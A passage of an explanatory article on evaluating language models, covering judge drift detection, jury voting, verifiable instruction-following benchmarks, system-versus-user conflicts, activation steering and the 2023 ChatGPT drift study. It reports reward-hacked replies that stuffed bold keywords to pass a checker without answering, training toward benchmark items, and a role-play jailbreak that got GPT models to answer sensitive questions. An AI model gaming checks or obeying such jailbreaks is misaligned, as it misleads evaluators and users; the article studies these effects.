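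Newer judges are not always stricter, as the table shows, but some are. In a smaller test on hosted models, GPT-5.5 was 0.73 SD stricter than GPT-5.4 on the pool. Zhang and Yang used dated snapshots for that test but couldn't confirm that the weights behind the names stayed fixed, which they could do with open-weight judges. Upgrading an open-weight judge also shifts its scoring, but the researcher decides when to upgrade and can keep the old version.

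### Attributing a drop to the product or the judge

So far the answers stayed fixed, so only the judge or chance could change the scores. The cause is harder to identify when a company monitors a chatbot by having a hosted judge score new conversations as they arrive. If the scores fall, either the chatbot has got worse or the judge has changed.

Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, separates the two with anchors that have human labels. The procedure works as follows:

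1. Before monitoring starts, set aside 200 items with human scores. Have the judge score them all, and record the average gap $g_0$ between the judge and the people.
2. During monitoring, after every few new items, pick an anchor at random and have the current judge score it again.
3. Track whether the gap on the anchors has moved from $g_0$, and separately track whether the scores of new items have fallen.
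4. If the anchor alarm goes off, before the product alarm or within a set number of items after it, blame the judge. If only the product alarm goes off in that time, blame the product.

If the anchors' scores change, the cause must be the judge and not a worse chatbot, because the chatbot wrote no new text for them.

The third step needs some care, because a test that someone repeats after every item will eventually give a false alarm. Li avoids this with a betting scheme. Start with one unit of money and, after each anchor, multiply it by a factor:

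$$M_n = \prod_{i=1}^{n} \big(1 + \lambda_i (g_i - g_0)\big).$$

Here $g_i$ is the latest gap, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 like $g_0$, and $\lambda_i$ is a stake chosen from earlier results only. If the judge hasn't changed, each factor averages 1, so the bet has no expected profit. The chance that $M_n$ ever reaches 100 is then at most 1%, however often someone checks. If the judge has become more lenient, the factors average more than 1 and the money grows. A second bet with the sign reversed covers stricter judges. Five rating scales require ten bets, so the total risk of a false alarm is at most 10%. Repeating a standard significance test on recent anchors, the common alternative, gave false alarms in 75% of the runs where nothing had changed.

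Li tested the method on simulated streams of 1,200 items from HelpSteer2's chatbot answers and from rated TL;DR summaries. In one test, the judge switched from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash after 300 items, which raised most average scores by less than 0.08 on a scale from 0 to 1. With an anchor after every fifth item, the method detected the switch in all 60 runs on the chatbot answers and in 50 of 60 on the summaries. With 50 anchors, one used every twenty items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset. Detection was also slow, typically taking about 500 items, or 100 anchor scores, on the chatbot answers.

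This switch was not attributed to the product in any run, but that was partly guaranteed, because the product alarm reacts only to falling scores and the new judge gave higher ones. A stricter scoring prompt was a fairer test. In 120 runs on the chatbot answers, Li's rule correctly identified the judge as the cause in 110 when the anchor alarm could go off up to 300 items after the product alarm. With a limit of 50 items, it wrongly identified the product as the cause in 29. The product alarm relies on scores from the same altered judge, and if anchors are too rare, it goes off long before they can reveal that the judge has changed.

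In half of those 120 runs the product had also got worse, but the rule is designed to flag the judge even then. So when the rule flags the judge, the product may also have got worse, and nobody can trust its scores until someone has recalibrated the judge.

The attribution depends on keeping the anchor items, their human labels and the starting gap fixed. The scoring prompt counts as part of the judge, so the stricter prompt set off the same alarm as a new model. To tell whether the provider changed something, a researcher therefore also has to keep the prompt, the temperature, the order of answers and the software that reads the verdict constant. Yang and colleagues, for example, found their largest shifts in accuracy when they let two judges debate, but their software counted an unreadable first verdict as a vote for answer A and didn't record how often that happened, so they could not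 tell how much of the shift came from the debate.

Li's method also tracks an average, so a change like Gemma's, stricter on weak items and more lenient on strong ones, could largely cancel out across the anchors and go unnoticed. If people's standards change, the old human labels become a poor reference, so the anchors need fresh labels from time to time.

### Overlapping runs and human labels

A changed judge is easier to detect in a benchmark such as AlpacaEval than in a live product, because the benchmark already stores the tested models' answers. Its maintainers can send these answers to the current judge at any time, without access to the models that wrote them. If the scores move by more than they do between repeat runs with the same judge, the judge has changed.

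When a replacement is planned, the old and new judges can score the same frozen answers while both are available. This comparison is inexpensive and precise. If the two judges from the invented example disagree on 20% of 805 instructions, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is about 1.5 points, so a ten-point jump is easy to detect without human labels.

The overlap has to include several models because the jump in score may differ between them. If the new judge correctly identifies 90% of wins, the old one identified 80%, and both identify losses equally well, a model with a true win rate of 20% gains two points and one with 80% gains eight. Subtracting the same offset from every score would therefore penalise weak models. Rescoring every saved answer with the new judge and publishing both sets of scores for the overlap period is safer. With a hosted judge, this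 has to happen before the provider withdraws the old version.

An overlap measures the difference between two judges but doesn't show which is closer to human opinion. For that, people have to label some of the answers. The labels give estimates of $s$ and $q$, and solving the earlier equation for the true win rate gives

$$w = \frac{W_{\text{obs}} + q - 1}{s + q - 1}.$$

For the replacement judge in the example, the formula gives $(0.6 + 0.7 - 1)/(0.9 + 0.7 - 1) = 0.5$, the correct value. The formula comes from work on medical tests in the 1970s. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) worked out the uncertainty that remains when $s$ and $q$ are only estimates.

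That uncertainty is large. With 100 labelled wins and 100 labelled losses, their variance formula puts the corrected win rate in the example at 50% plus or minus 9 points, even if the judge scores an unlimited number of pairs. That margin is almost as large as the ten-point jump the correction removes. Getting to plus or minus 5 points takes about 640 labels. Lee and colleagues give a case in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide, but it is unusually easy because the corrected rate is zero and the interval can't extend below that.

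If the judge is barely better than guessing, $s + q - 1$ is close to zero, and small errors in the estimates of $s$ and $q$ produce large errors in $w$. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that using one set of estimates for many tested models requires assuming that the judge errs at the same rates on all of them. A judge that favours long answers or its own family's style breaks this assumption. After the judge is replaced, the human labels remain usable, but the new judge has to score the labelled answers before anyone can estimate its $s$ and $q$.

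The labelled items also need to resemble the full pool that the judge will score. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 fell on different sides of the acceptance threshold for 12.5% of Zhang and Yang's 48 anchor proposals, but for 33% of the full pool. Zhang and Yang propose a check before any upgrade that takes about 200 judge calls and looks for collapsed scores, then changes in ranking, then a shift in leniency. It correctly flagged a shift between the two GPT versions but understated its size. They also set its thresholds after seeing much of their data, so it needs testing on upgrades that they didn't choose.

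### Why juries add little

Another idea is to have several models vote, so that the result depends less on any single judge. If the judges' errors were independent, a majority vote of nine judges that are each right 70% of the time would be right about 90% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on questions about how two sentences relate, such as whether one follows from the other. A hundred people had answered each question, and their majority counted as correct. With $k$ judges whose errors have an average correlation of $\bar\phi$, the number of independent votes that would carry the same information is

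$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar\phi}.$$

The measured correlation $\bar\phi$ was 0.39 on the main dataset, so the nine judges were equivalent to $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.39) \approx 2.2$ independent votes. At this correlation, adding more judges can't raise that number above $1/\bar\phi$, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

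| Dataset | Jury of nine | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 72.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 88.7% | 91.2% |

More complex ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors. Kohli deliberately included many questions on which people disagree, so some shared "errors" may be defensible answers. But the jury was also worth about two votes on RewardBench's preference pairs.

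Asking one model repeatedly is even worse. When Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same Qwen3 judge on LLMBar, the errors had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. Mixing model families helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product descriptions, errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a family and 0.34 between families. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten open-weight judges provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent votes, and that changing the family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

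Juries can still be useful. The one in *SynthAVE* was worth only 2.6 votes, yet it beat each of its members. Kohli's best single judge could be identified only because human answers were available, and a researcher without them might pick a poor judge. A jury should also make replacing a judge less disruptive. In a jury of nine, a new member can change the majority between two answers only when the other eight are evenly split. That protection is weaker if several members come from one provider that upgrades them together, and it doesn't correct errors that all the judges share.

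## Testing closed models with instructions a program can check

Some instructions don't need a judge. If a user asks for advice on stress without commas, a short program can search the answer for commas, and it will give the same result years later. Researchers use such instructions to study the hosted model itself. These tests are narrower, because the program can't check whether the advice is good.

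### IFEval

*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, the best-known test of this kind. It covers 25 types of instruction, such as using a keyword a set number of times, writing a set number of paragraphs, answering entirely in one language, avoiding commas and finishing with an exact phrase. The researchers made its 541 prompts by attaching one to three randomly chosen instructions to a request, using a language model to remove illogical combinations and reword the rest, and then editing every prompt by hand. The rewording matters because a model might handle one phrasing of an instruction well and another badly.

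Suppose a researcher asks a model for the five most common causes of stress in under 50 words, with no commas and a question at the end. IFEval has instruction types for the word limit and the ban on commas. It has none for ending with a question, but a program can check whether the last character is a question mark. The model replies with two lines, "Sure, here are five common causes:" and "Work and money and relationships and health and family. Which of these affects you most?"

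| Instruction | Strict score | Loose score |
|---|---|---|
| Under 50 words | Pass (21 words) | Pass |
| No commas | Fail (comma after "Sure") | Pass once the first line is removed |
| Ends with a question | Pass | Pass |
| All three | Fail | Pass |

Strict scoring checks the reply as written. Loose scoring checks eight versions of it: the original, and those made by removing the first line, the last line or the asterisks that mark bold and italic text, in every combination. An instruction counts as followed if any version satisfies it. This keeps a polite opening line from causing a failure, but it also passes some replies that break the instruction. For example, a 60-word answer passes a 50-word limit if its first line has 15 words. A reply can also pass when no single version satisfies every instruction, because different versions can satisfy different instructions.

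The example also gives two different accuracies under strict scoring. The reply follows two of three instructions, but it fails the prompt as a whole. Let $c_{pk}$ equal 1 if the reply to prompt $p$ follows the $k$th of its $K_p$ instructions, and 0 otherwise. Over $P$ prompts,

$$\text{prompt-level} = \frac{1}{P}\sum_p \prod_{k=1}^{K_p} c_{pk}, \qquad \text{instruction-level} = \frac{\sum_p \sum_k c_{pk}}{\sum_p K_p}.$$

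Prompt-level accuracy is the stricter measure. A model that follows each of three instructions 90% of the time, independently, follows all three only $0.9^3 \approx 73\%$ of the time.

Zhou and colleagues collected GPT-4's answers through the API in November 2023. GPT-4's strict accuracy was 76.9% by prompt and 83.6% by instruction, and loose scoring added about two points to each. PaLM 2 S, a small Google model, had strict accuracies of 43.1% and 55.8%.

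### IFBench and the drop on new constraints

By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, suspected that these models had learned IFEval's 25 instruction types rather than the general skill of following instructions. At least one developer had openly trained for these types. The technical report on Nemotron-4 describes training data built from IFEval's list of constraints.

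Their benchmark, IFBench, has 58 new constraints. One requires two statements for every question in the response, and another requires words that begin with successive letters of the alphabet. The group attached the constraints to requests from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, using only requests held back from its public release. After people checked that each constraint suited its request, 300 prompts remained.

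Leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 4 Sonnet scored below 50%, although OpenAI's o3 did better. *STAIF* (2026), which proposes a new training method, reports prompt-level scores for three existing models on both benchmarks.

| Model | IFEval, strict | IFBench, strict | IFBench, loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87.8% | 38.7% | 43.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 86.4% | 39.7% | 43.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 89.8% | 39.7% | 50.3% |

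Pyatkin and colleagues read the drop of about 50 points as overfitting to IFEval. But part of the drop must come from the difficulty of their constraints, which they chose to be hard. Writing a sensible answer in alphabetical order, for example, is hard even with practice at following rules about commas. GPT-4's score of 77% can't come from training on IFEval, because the benchmark came out in the same month as the test. A model can evidently do fairly well on the 25 types of instruction without having seen the benchmark.

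The better evidence for overfitting comes from training experiments on open-weight models, where the group controlled the data. They trained the models by reinforcement learning, with the checking programs as the reward. A model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and tested on limits of 1 to 20 did worse than a model trained on the tested range. Adding IFEval's own constraint types to the training mix raised the IFEval score but made less difference on IFBench. Training on similar constraints can therefore raise a score without an equal gain in general instruction following.

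Training against a checking program can also make a model's answers worse. It raised the IFEval score of Tülu 3, an open-weight model with eight billion parameters, from 81.1% to 92.2% and its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%, but lowered its AlpacaEval 2 score from 33.5% to 21.3%. One over-optimised reply, to a problem about the best price for a flower shop's plants, would pass a keyword check because it was full of the required keywords in bold, but it never gave the price.

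The group tried a combined reward. A reply that satisfied a constraint earned an extra point if a general reward model also rated it highly and lost half a point if the model did not. This restored the AlpacaEval score to 31.6%, but the IFBench score was only 30%. A study that reports a high score on checkable instructions therefore also needs separate evidence that the replies are still useful.

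### Closed models in 2026

Scores on IFBench have since risen a great deal. In May 2026, Ai2, the institute where Pyatkin and colleagues built the benchmark, published results for current models in *Why Artificial Analysis uses Ai2's IFBench instruction-following eval*. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company whose Intelligence Index combines several benchmarks, ran the tests.

| Model | IFBench | Intelligence Index |
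|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 82.9% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 77.1% | 57 |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.9% | 60 |
| GPT-5.4 | 73.9% | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.3% to 58.6% (range for three Claude models) | 57 |

Claude Opus 4.7 matched Gemini and GPT-5.4 on the index but trailed them by at least 15 points on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis suggests that most labs focus on coding and tool use, and that precise instruction following rarely improves as a result. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it against the developers' training data. IFBench's constraints and checking programs have been public since 2025, so a model that scores high in 2026 may have already seen them in training.

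As of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* puts Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each, a difference of about one prompt in 300. *ComplexIF* (2026) calculates a margin of error of 5.6 points for an IFBench score near 45%, and the same calculation gives about 4.2 points near 83%. The order of the top three is therefore meaningless, but the gap between the Claude models and the others is far too large to be chance.

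Scores from different publishers are harder to compare because their settings differ. Switching to loose scoring alone raises Gemini 2.5's IFBench score by more than ten points. Liquid AI reports that it uses loose scoring and averages five attempts per prompt at temperature 0.6. Without such details, readers can't tell whether two published scores measure the same thing.

A newer benchmark shows that strong models still have trouble with some simple constraints. *LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) asks a model to draft a document. In some tasks, each constraint applies to one section. For example, the history of the ice hockey championships might have to be in German and the rest in English. In other tasks, every constraint applies to the whole document. GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged between 0.88 and 0.96 out of 1 on the single-section tasks,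 but between 0.65 and 0.72 on the whole-document tasks, even though those contained far fewer constraints.

The measured gap between two models also depends on the task. GPT-5 nano, a much weaker model than GPT-5.5, matched it on whole-document tasks, where both scored 0.71. On sectioned tasks, GPT-5 nano scored 0.59 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.96. These scores depend partly on an open-weight model, Gemma 4, which judges whether each section has the required content and agreed only moderately with human annotators.

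### When the system and the user disagree

IFEval excludes prompts whose instructions contradict each other. Real applications can't exclude such conflicts, which can arise when a user's message contradicts the developer's standing instructions in the system message. In 2024, OpenAI's published rules for its models gave priority to the developer's instructions in these cases.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested this with conflicts that a program can score. For example, a system message might require at least ten sentences while the user asks for a blog post of fewer than five. They combined 100 tasks with six pairs of incompatible constraints and put each constraint in the system message in turn, which gave 1,200 prompts. Every reply follows only the system's constraint, only the user's, or neither. Before testing the conflicts, they checked that the models could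 follow each constraint alone.

| Model | One constraint alone | Obeys the system in a conflict | Same, with the system constraint emphasised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% |
| Claude | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% |
| Llama 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% |
| Qwen | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% |
| Llama 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% |

The models can write ten sentences when nothing else competes, so inability explains little of the drop. Many models prefer one constraint over the other, which Geng and colleagues measured by putting both in the user's message. A model that always writes the longer text, whichever message asks for it, would follow the system message in exactly half of the length conflicts, because each constraint appears there half the time. GPT-4o's 47% is therefore not evidence by itself that it gives the system message priority.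 Its 63.8% with the added sentence "You must always follow this constraint" is higher than fixed preferences could produce, but that sentence might have worked just as well in the user's message.

The models rarely pointed out the contradiction. GPT-4o did so in 12% of replies and Claude in under 3%. Those models are now old, and providers have since had time to train for such conflicts. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) extends the design by varying how strictly the system prompt sets out the order of priority and how the user asks for the forbidden thing. It also hides conflicting instructions in the output of tools the model calls.

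### Rival explanations of a failure

Repeated checks show how often the served system breaks an instruction on the tested prompts, but not why. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) divides compliance into three steps: identifying the instructions, working out which take priority, and producing a reply that satisfies them. If a reply contains a comma despite an instruction to use none, the check doesn't show which step failed.

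With a closed model, the researcher's main tool is to change the prompt and see whether the failure rate changes.

| Possible explanation | Change to the prompt | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The model misread the instruction | Reword it several ways | Compliance varies sharply with the wording |
| It can't comply | Give the instruction alone, with an easy task | It still fails |
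| A visible instruction took priority | Remove the competing instruction | Compliance recovers |
| A hidden prompt or filter overruled it | No direct test | – |
| It passes because it trained on similar items | Use an equally hard new constraint | Compliance falls |
| It passes out of habit | Remove the instruction | The reply still satisfies it |

Suppose a model avoids commas in 60 of 100 replies to the three-part stress prompt, but in 98 of 100 when "no commas" is the only instruction. It can evidently understand the instruction and write without commas, so the 40 failures probably come from combining it with the others. The researcher can then drop the word limit and the closing question one at a time to see which one interferes.

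*ComplexIF* applied the same logic to long conversations, where a model might lose track of earlier instructions. Between 4 and 10 user turns, each extra turn changed the success rate by 0.53 points (standard error 0.46), so conversation length had no detectable effect in that range.

A model may miss a length limit because it doesn't track how much it has written. *LIFEBench* (2025) asks models to report the length of their own replies and, in a second test, to count as they write. If a model misses the limit by writing 80 words but reports 50, it may have lost count, whereas a correct report of 80 points to a different problem. These reports are only suggestive, because a model can generate a plausible number that it didn't use to decide when to stop.

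Successes need the same scrutiny. *Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 versions of leading models on coding tasks. All 12 were less accurate on rules that go against their usual behaviour than on the full set of rules, by 5.8 points on average, so some passes came from usual behaviour that already satisfied the rule. A model judge helped decide most of these verdicts, but anyone can run the same control with a checking program by leaving the instruction out of the request and counting how often the reply still satisfies it.

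Two of the explanations remain hard to test. To show that training on similar items inflated a score, a researcher needs new constraints that are exactly as hard as the old ones, but can't tell which constraints are new to a closed model without access to its training data. Changing the numbers inside a familiar constraint, as Pyatkin and colleagues did, is a reasonable substitute. The effect of hidden prompts is even harder to test, because a researcher can add instructions to a request but can't remove the provider's. A stop reason that reports a content filter explains a failure only when the filter cut off the reply.

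### Looking inside open-weight models

Researchers who have a model's weights can examine what it computes before it produces the first word of its reply. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Two studies used activations to investigate how models process instructions.

Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?*, trained linear probes on open-weight models' activations to predict, from the representation of the prompt alone, whether the reply would follow the instruction. The probes worked on new tasks but not on new types of instruction, so they had not found a general signal of instruction following. Moving the activations in the direction that the probe associated with success improved compliance more than random changes did. This direction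 was related more to the prompt's phrasing than to the difficulty of the task or the instruction, which suggests that rewording a prompt is a sensible first test on closed models too. "Know" is a strong word for this result, because the probe shows only that the activations contain information about success. Only the experiment that changed the activations bears on whether the model uses that information.

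Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, went further and tried to supply the instruction through the activations. They worked with Phi-3, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Gemma 2, and followed these steps:

1. Give the model pairs of requests that differ only in an instruction, such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with and without a demand for JSON.
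2. Record the activations $\mathbf{x}_i$ (without) and $\mathbf{x}_i^+$ (with) at the last token of each prompt, at one layer.
3. Average the differences and scale the result to length 1, which gives a direction $\mathbf{u}$ for the instruction.
4. On a new request without the instruction, add $c\,\mathbf{u}$ to the activations at that layer while the model writes.

For format instructions, they set the amount to

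$$c = \bar z - \mathbf{x}'^{\top}\mathbf{u},$$

where $\mathbf{x}'$ is the new request's activation and $\bar z$ is the average of $\mathbf{x}_i^{+\top}\mathbf{u}$ over the prompts that contained the instruction. If that average is 5 and the new request measures 2 along the same direction, $c$ is 3. The model's activations then look, along this one direction, as if someone had asked for JSON.

On IFEval's format instructions, the models satisfied about 10% of the checks by accident when the prompt didn't mention the instruction, and steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, the models satisfied between 60% and 90% of the checks before steering, and steering clearly improved two of the four models. These gains help distinguish between the rival explanations, because a model that complies after a small amount of steering was already able to comply.

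Even with steering, the models missed about 70% of the unwritten instructions, so one direction captures only part of what a written instruction does. The researchers had to find a suitable layer for each instruction, and they applied no steering when no layer helped in validation. All four models are small by current standards, so the results may not carry over to a model such as GPT-5.5.

Neither experiment can run through a text-only API, because probing requires reading activations in the middle of the computation and steering requires changing them there. Researchers have used log probabilities, which come from the model's last step, to infer a closed model's hidden dimension, the number of activations it keeps for each token. But knowing that number doesn't reveal the activations' values or provide a way to change them.

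## Comparing ChatGPT's versions of March and June 2023

Any test of a closed model covers one version, and the next version may behave differently. By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that GPT-4 had become worse since its release. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models behind ChatGPT, on the same questions and found large differences. Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider, but the study's critics interpreted the results differently.

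### Eight tasks, with length and mismatch

OpenAI offered a dated snapshot from each month through its API, so Chen and colleagues could send identical prompts to both versions. They left the system prompt at its default and set the temperature to 0.1 to reduce random variation. Each task had its own main score.

| Task (number of questions) | Score | GPT-4, March to June | GPT-3.5, March to June |
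|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite (1,000) | Correct | 84.0% to 51.1% | 49.6% to 76.2% |
| Counting "happy" numbers (500) | Correct | 83.6% to 35.2% | 30.6% to 48.2% |
| Sensitive questions (100) | Answered directly | 21.0% to 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.0% |
| Opinion survey (1,506) | Answered directly | 97.6% to about 23% | 94.3% to 96.7% |
| Questions needing several sources (7,405) | Exact match | 1.2% to 37.8% | 22.8% to 14.0% |
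| Programming problems (50) | Accepted as written | 52.0% to 10.0% | 22.0% to 2.0% |
| US medical exam (340) | Correct | 86.6% to 82.1% | 54.3% to 54.7% |
| Visual puzzles (467) | Exact match | 24.6% to 27.2% | 10.9% to 14.3% |

Models are not supposed to answer the sensitive questions, so a lower score is better there, and GPT-4's drop from 21% to 5% suggests stronger safety training or filtering. Its June version also resisted a well-known jailbreak better. When Chen and colleagues wrapped the same questions in a story that casts the model as an amoral chatbot, GPT-4 answered 78% of them in March and 31% in June, while GPT-3.5 answered nearly all of them in both months.

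They also measured the length of each reply in characters and the mismatch, which is the share of questions on which the two versions give different final answers. Mismatch includes changes that cancel out in the accuracy score. On the medical exam, GPT-3.5's accuracy changed by less than a percentage point, but 27.9% of its answers were different. The June version corrected some old errors and made about as many new ones.

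### Prime numbers and the instruction to reason

The most widely discussed result came from questions such as "Is 17077 a prime number?" The prompt told the model to think step by step and then answer "[Yes]" or "[No]". Asking a model to think step by step is called chain-of-thought prompting, and it often helps because the model can build on the intermediate results it has written.

GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%. It stopped writing out any steps, and its average reply shrank from 638 characters to 3.9, about the length of "[No]". GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. In March it tended to write "[No]" and then reason to the opposite conclusion, and these replies counted as wrong. In June it usually reasoned before answering.

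To see how much the instruction to reason mattered, Chen and colleagues repeated the test without it.

| Version | Without the instruction | With it | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 59.6% | 84.0% | +24.4 |
| GPT-4, June | 51.0% | 51.1% | +0.1 |
| GPT-3.5, March | 50.5% | 49.6% | −0.9 |
| GPT-3.5, June | 60.4% | 76.2% | +15.8 |

Most of GPT-4's drop therefore comes from losing the benefit of the instruction. The other arithmetic task, counting the happy numbers in a short range, gives clearer evidence of this. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits eventually gives 1. Without the instruction to reason, GPT-4 improved slightly, from 27.0% in March to 32.0% in June. With the instruction, it fell from 83.6% to 35.2%.

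### Direct tests of instruction following

Chen and colleagues suspected that a decline in instruction following caused several of these changes. Ordinary benchmarks can't isolate such a decline, because a model may also answer wrongly when it lacks knowledge. Chen and colleagues therefore wrote simple instructions that require little knowledge, much like those in later benchmarks checked by programs.

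| Instruction to GPT-4 | Material | Followed in March | Followed in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer yes or no in square brackets | 200 paper abstracts | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| Don't say "sorry" or "as an AI model" | 100 sensitive questions | 74.0% | 19.0% |
| Use only words that start or end with a given letter | 20 requests | 55.0% | 10.0% |
| Put brackets around the first letter of every word | 200 paper abstracts | 13.0% | 7.5% |

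The apparent total collapse in the first row comes from a capital letter. The March version wrote "[yes]" and the June version wrote "[Yes]", which the scoring counted as a failure. A reader would probably accept either, and a checker that ignored capitals would have passed most of the June answers. But a program that searches for the exact text "[yes]" would still break.

The second and third rows are better evidence of a decline. When told not to say "sorry", the June version replied "Sorry, but I can't assist with that." When asked to describe machine learning using only words that end in "n", the March version listed words such as "computation" and "recognition", while the June version wrote ordinary sentences. However, the third row is based on only 20 requests, of which the March version got 11 right and the June version 2. Both versions of GPT-4 did poorly on the task in the last row.

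Chen and colleagues then tested combinations of instructions on the first sentences of papers. Between March and June, accuracy on three simple instructions given singly changed little: −2 points for adding a comma to each word, +4 for removing quotation marks and −1 for capitalising every letter. When the instructions were paired, accuracy fell by 24 points for commas with quotation marks and by 9.2 points for commas with capitals, but by only 1 point for quotation marks with capitals. When asked to capitalise each letter and add a comma to each word, the June version put a comma after every letter.

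These tests support the claim that GPT-4 followed several kinds of instruction less well in June, but not that it declined in general. On one of the eight tasks, answering questions that needed several sources, it improved from 1.2% to 37.8%. For this task, a program called LangChain passed GPT-4's replies to a search tool and required a fixed format. In one example, the March version correctly found that two politicians were both Democrats, but LangChain rejected the reply because of its format. The improvement may therefore be partly a gain in following format instructions. GPT-3.5 showed no consistent change.

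### Behaviour and capability

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, argued that readers had confused behaviour with capability. A capability is something a model can do under some prompt, and behaviour is what it does under the prompt it receives. Models acquire most capabilities in pretraining, which takes months, and companies don't repeat it for an existing model. Fine-tuning is cheap and frequent, and it can bring out or suppress a capability. A model's behaviour should therefore change much more between versions than its capabilities.

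On this view, the June version of GPT-4 may still have been able to work through a prime-number question but no longer did so when told to "think step by step". Narayanan and Kapoor said in an October 2023 talk that slightly different prompts would bring the capability out.

The distinction is sound, but it's hard to apply to a closed model. Through an API, a capability that is gone looks the same as one that nobody has found the right prompt for. If a new prompt restores the old performance, the capability was still there, but if twenty prompts fail, another might still work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore conclude only that the study contains no evidence that GPT-4 lost capabilities, not that it kept them all.

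### A test set with only primes

Their main objection to the arithmetic result was that all 500 numbers tested in the first version of the paper were prime, so the right answer was always yes. A model's score on such a set depends entirely on how often it labels a number prime.

A model that always answers "composite", regardless of the number, scores 50% on a balanced set of primes and composites and 0% on primes alone. A model that always answers "prime" also scores 50% on the balanced set, but 100% on primes alone. If an update turned the second model into the first, accuracy on a test with only primes would fall from 100% to 0%, although neither model can tell a prime from a composite.

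Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers and found that GPT-4 almost always guessed "prime" in March and "composite" in June, while GPT-3.5 moved in the opposite direction. Even when the models wrote out steps, they often listed the possible divisors and, without dividing by any of them, declared that none worked.

Chen and colleagues revised the paper in October 2023 and added 500 composites. The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from this balanced set, so the original choice of numbers does not by itself explain GPT-4's drop. The revised paper also reports how often each kind of number received each answer, so readers can calculate the scores on primes and composites separately.

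| | Primes correct | Composites correct | All correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "prime" | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Always "composite" | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-4, March | 97.6% | 70.4% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4, June | 2.4% | 99.8% | 51.1% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 14.8% | 84.4% | 49.6% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 86.8% | 65.6% | 76.2% |

GPT-4's June version behaves almost exactly like a model that always answers "composite". The March version does better than a model that always gives the same answer. The two groups used different composites, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the critics. Narayanan and Kapoor multiplied two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30, so that a model couldn't succeed by looking at the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and most of those are easy because about 67% of the composites in that range are even or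 end in 5.

Calling these numbers composite and all others prime would score 100% on primes, about 67% on composites and about 84% overall, matching GPT-4's March score. This doesn't prove that GPT-4 relied on the last digit, and Chen and colleagues found mostly sound logic, with some arithmetic mistakes, in the eight March answers they read. But a model could score 84% on this set without being able to test whether a number is prime, so the fall to 51.1% is no evidence that GPT-4 lost that ability. Under this prompt, the March version could at least spot obvious composites, while the June version didn't distinguish primes from composites at all.

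### Code inside formatting marks

The other main objection was to the programming task. The prompt asked for code only, and Chen and colleagues sent each reply unchanged to LeetCode, a website that runs programs against tests. In June, GPT-4 surrounded its code with the formatting marks that make code display neatly on a web page. LeetCode can't run a program with these marks, so it rejected replies whose code was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that Chen and colleagues had counted an attempt to be helpful as a failure and had never checked whether the code was correct.

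The revised paper includes that check. Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code and submitted the programs again.

| Version | Accepted as written | Accepted after removing other text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March | 52% | 52% |
| GPT-4, June | 10% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, March | 22% | 46% |
| GPT-3.5, June | 2% | 48% |

GPT-4's result is reversed. Its code was correct more often in June, though with only 50 problems the 18-point gain is a little under two standard errors and could be partly chance. It complied less often with the request for code only. A single "programming" score for these replies would have hidden either the probable gain in correctness or the clear loss in instruction following.

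### What survives the critique

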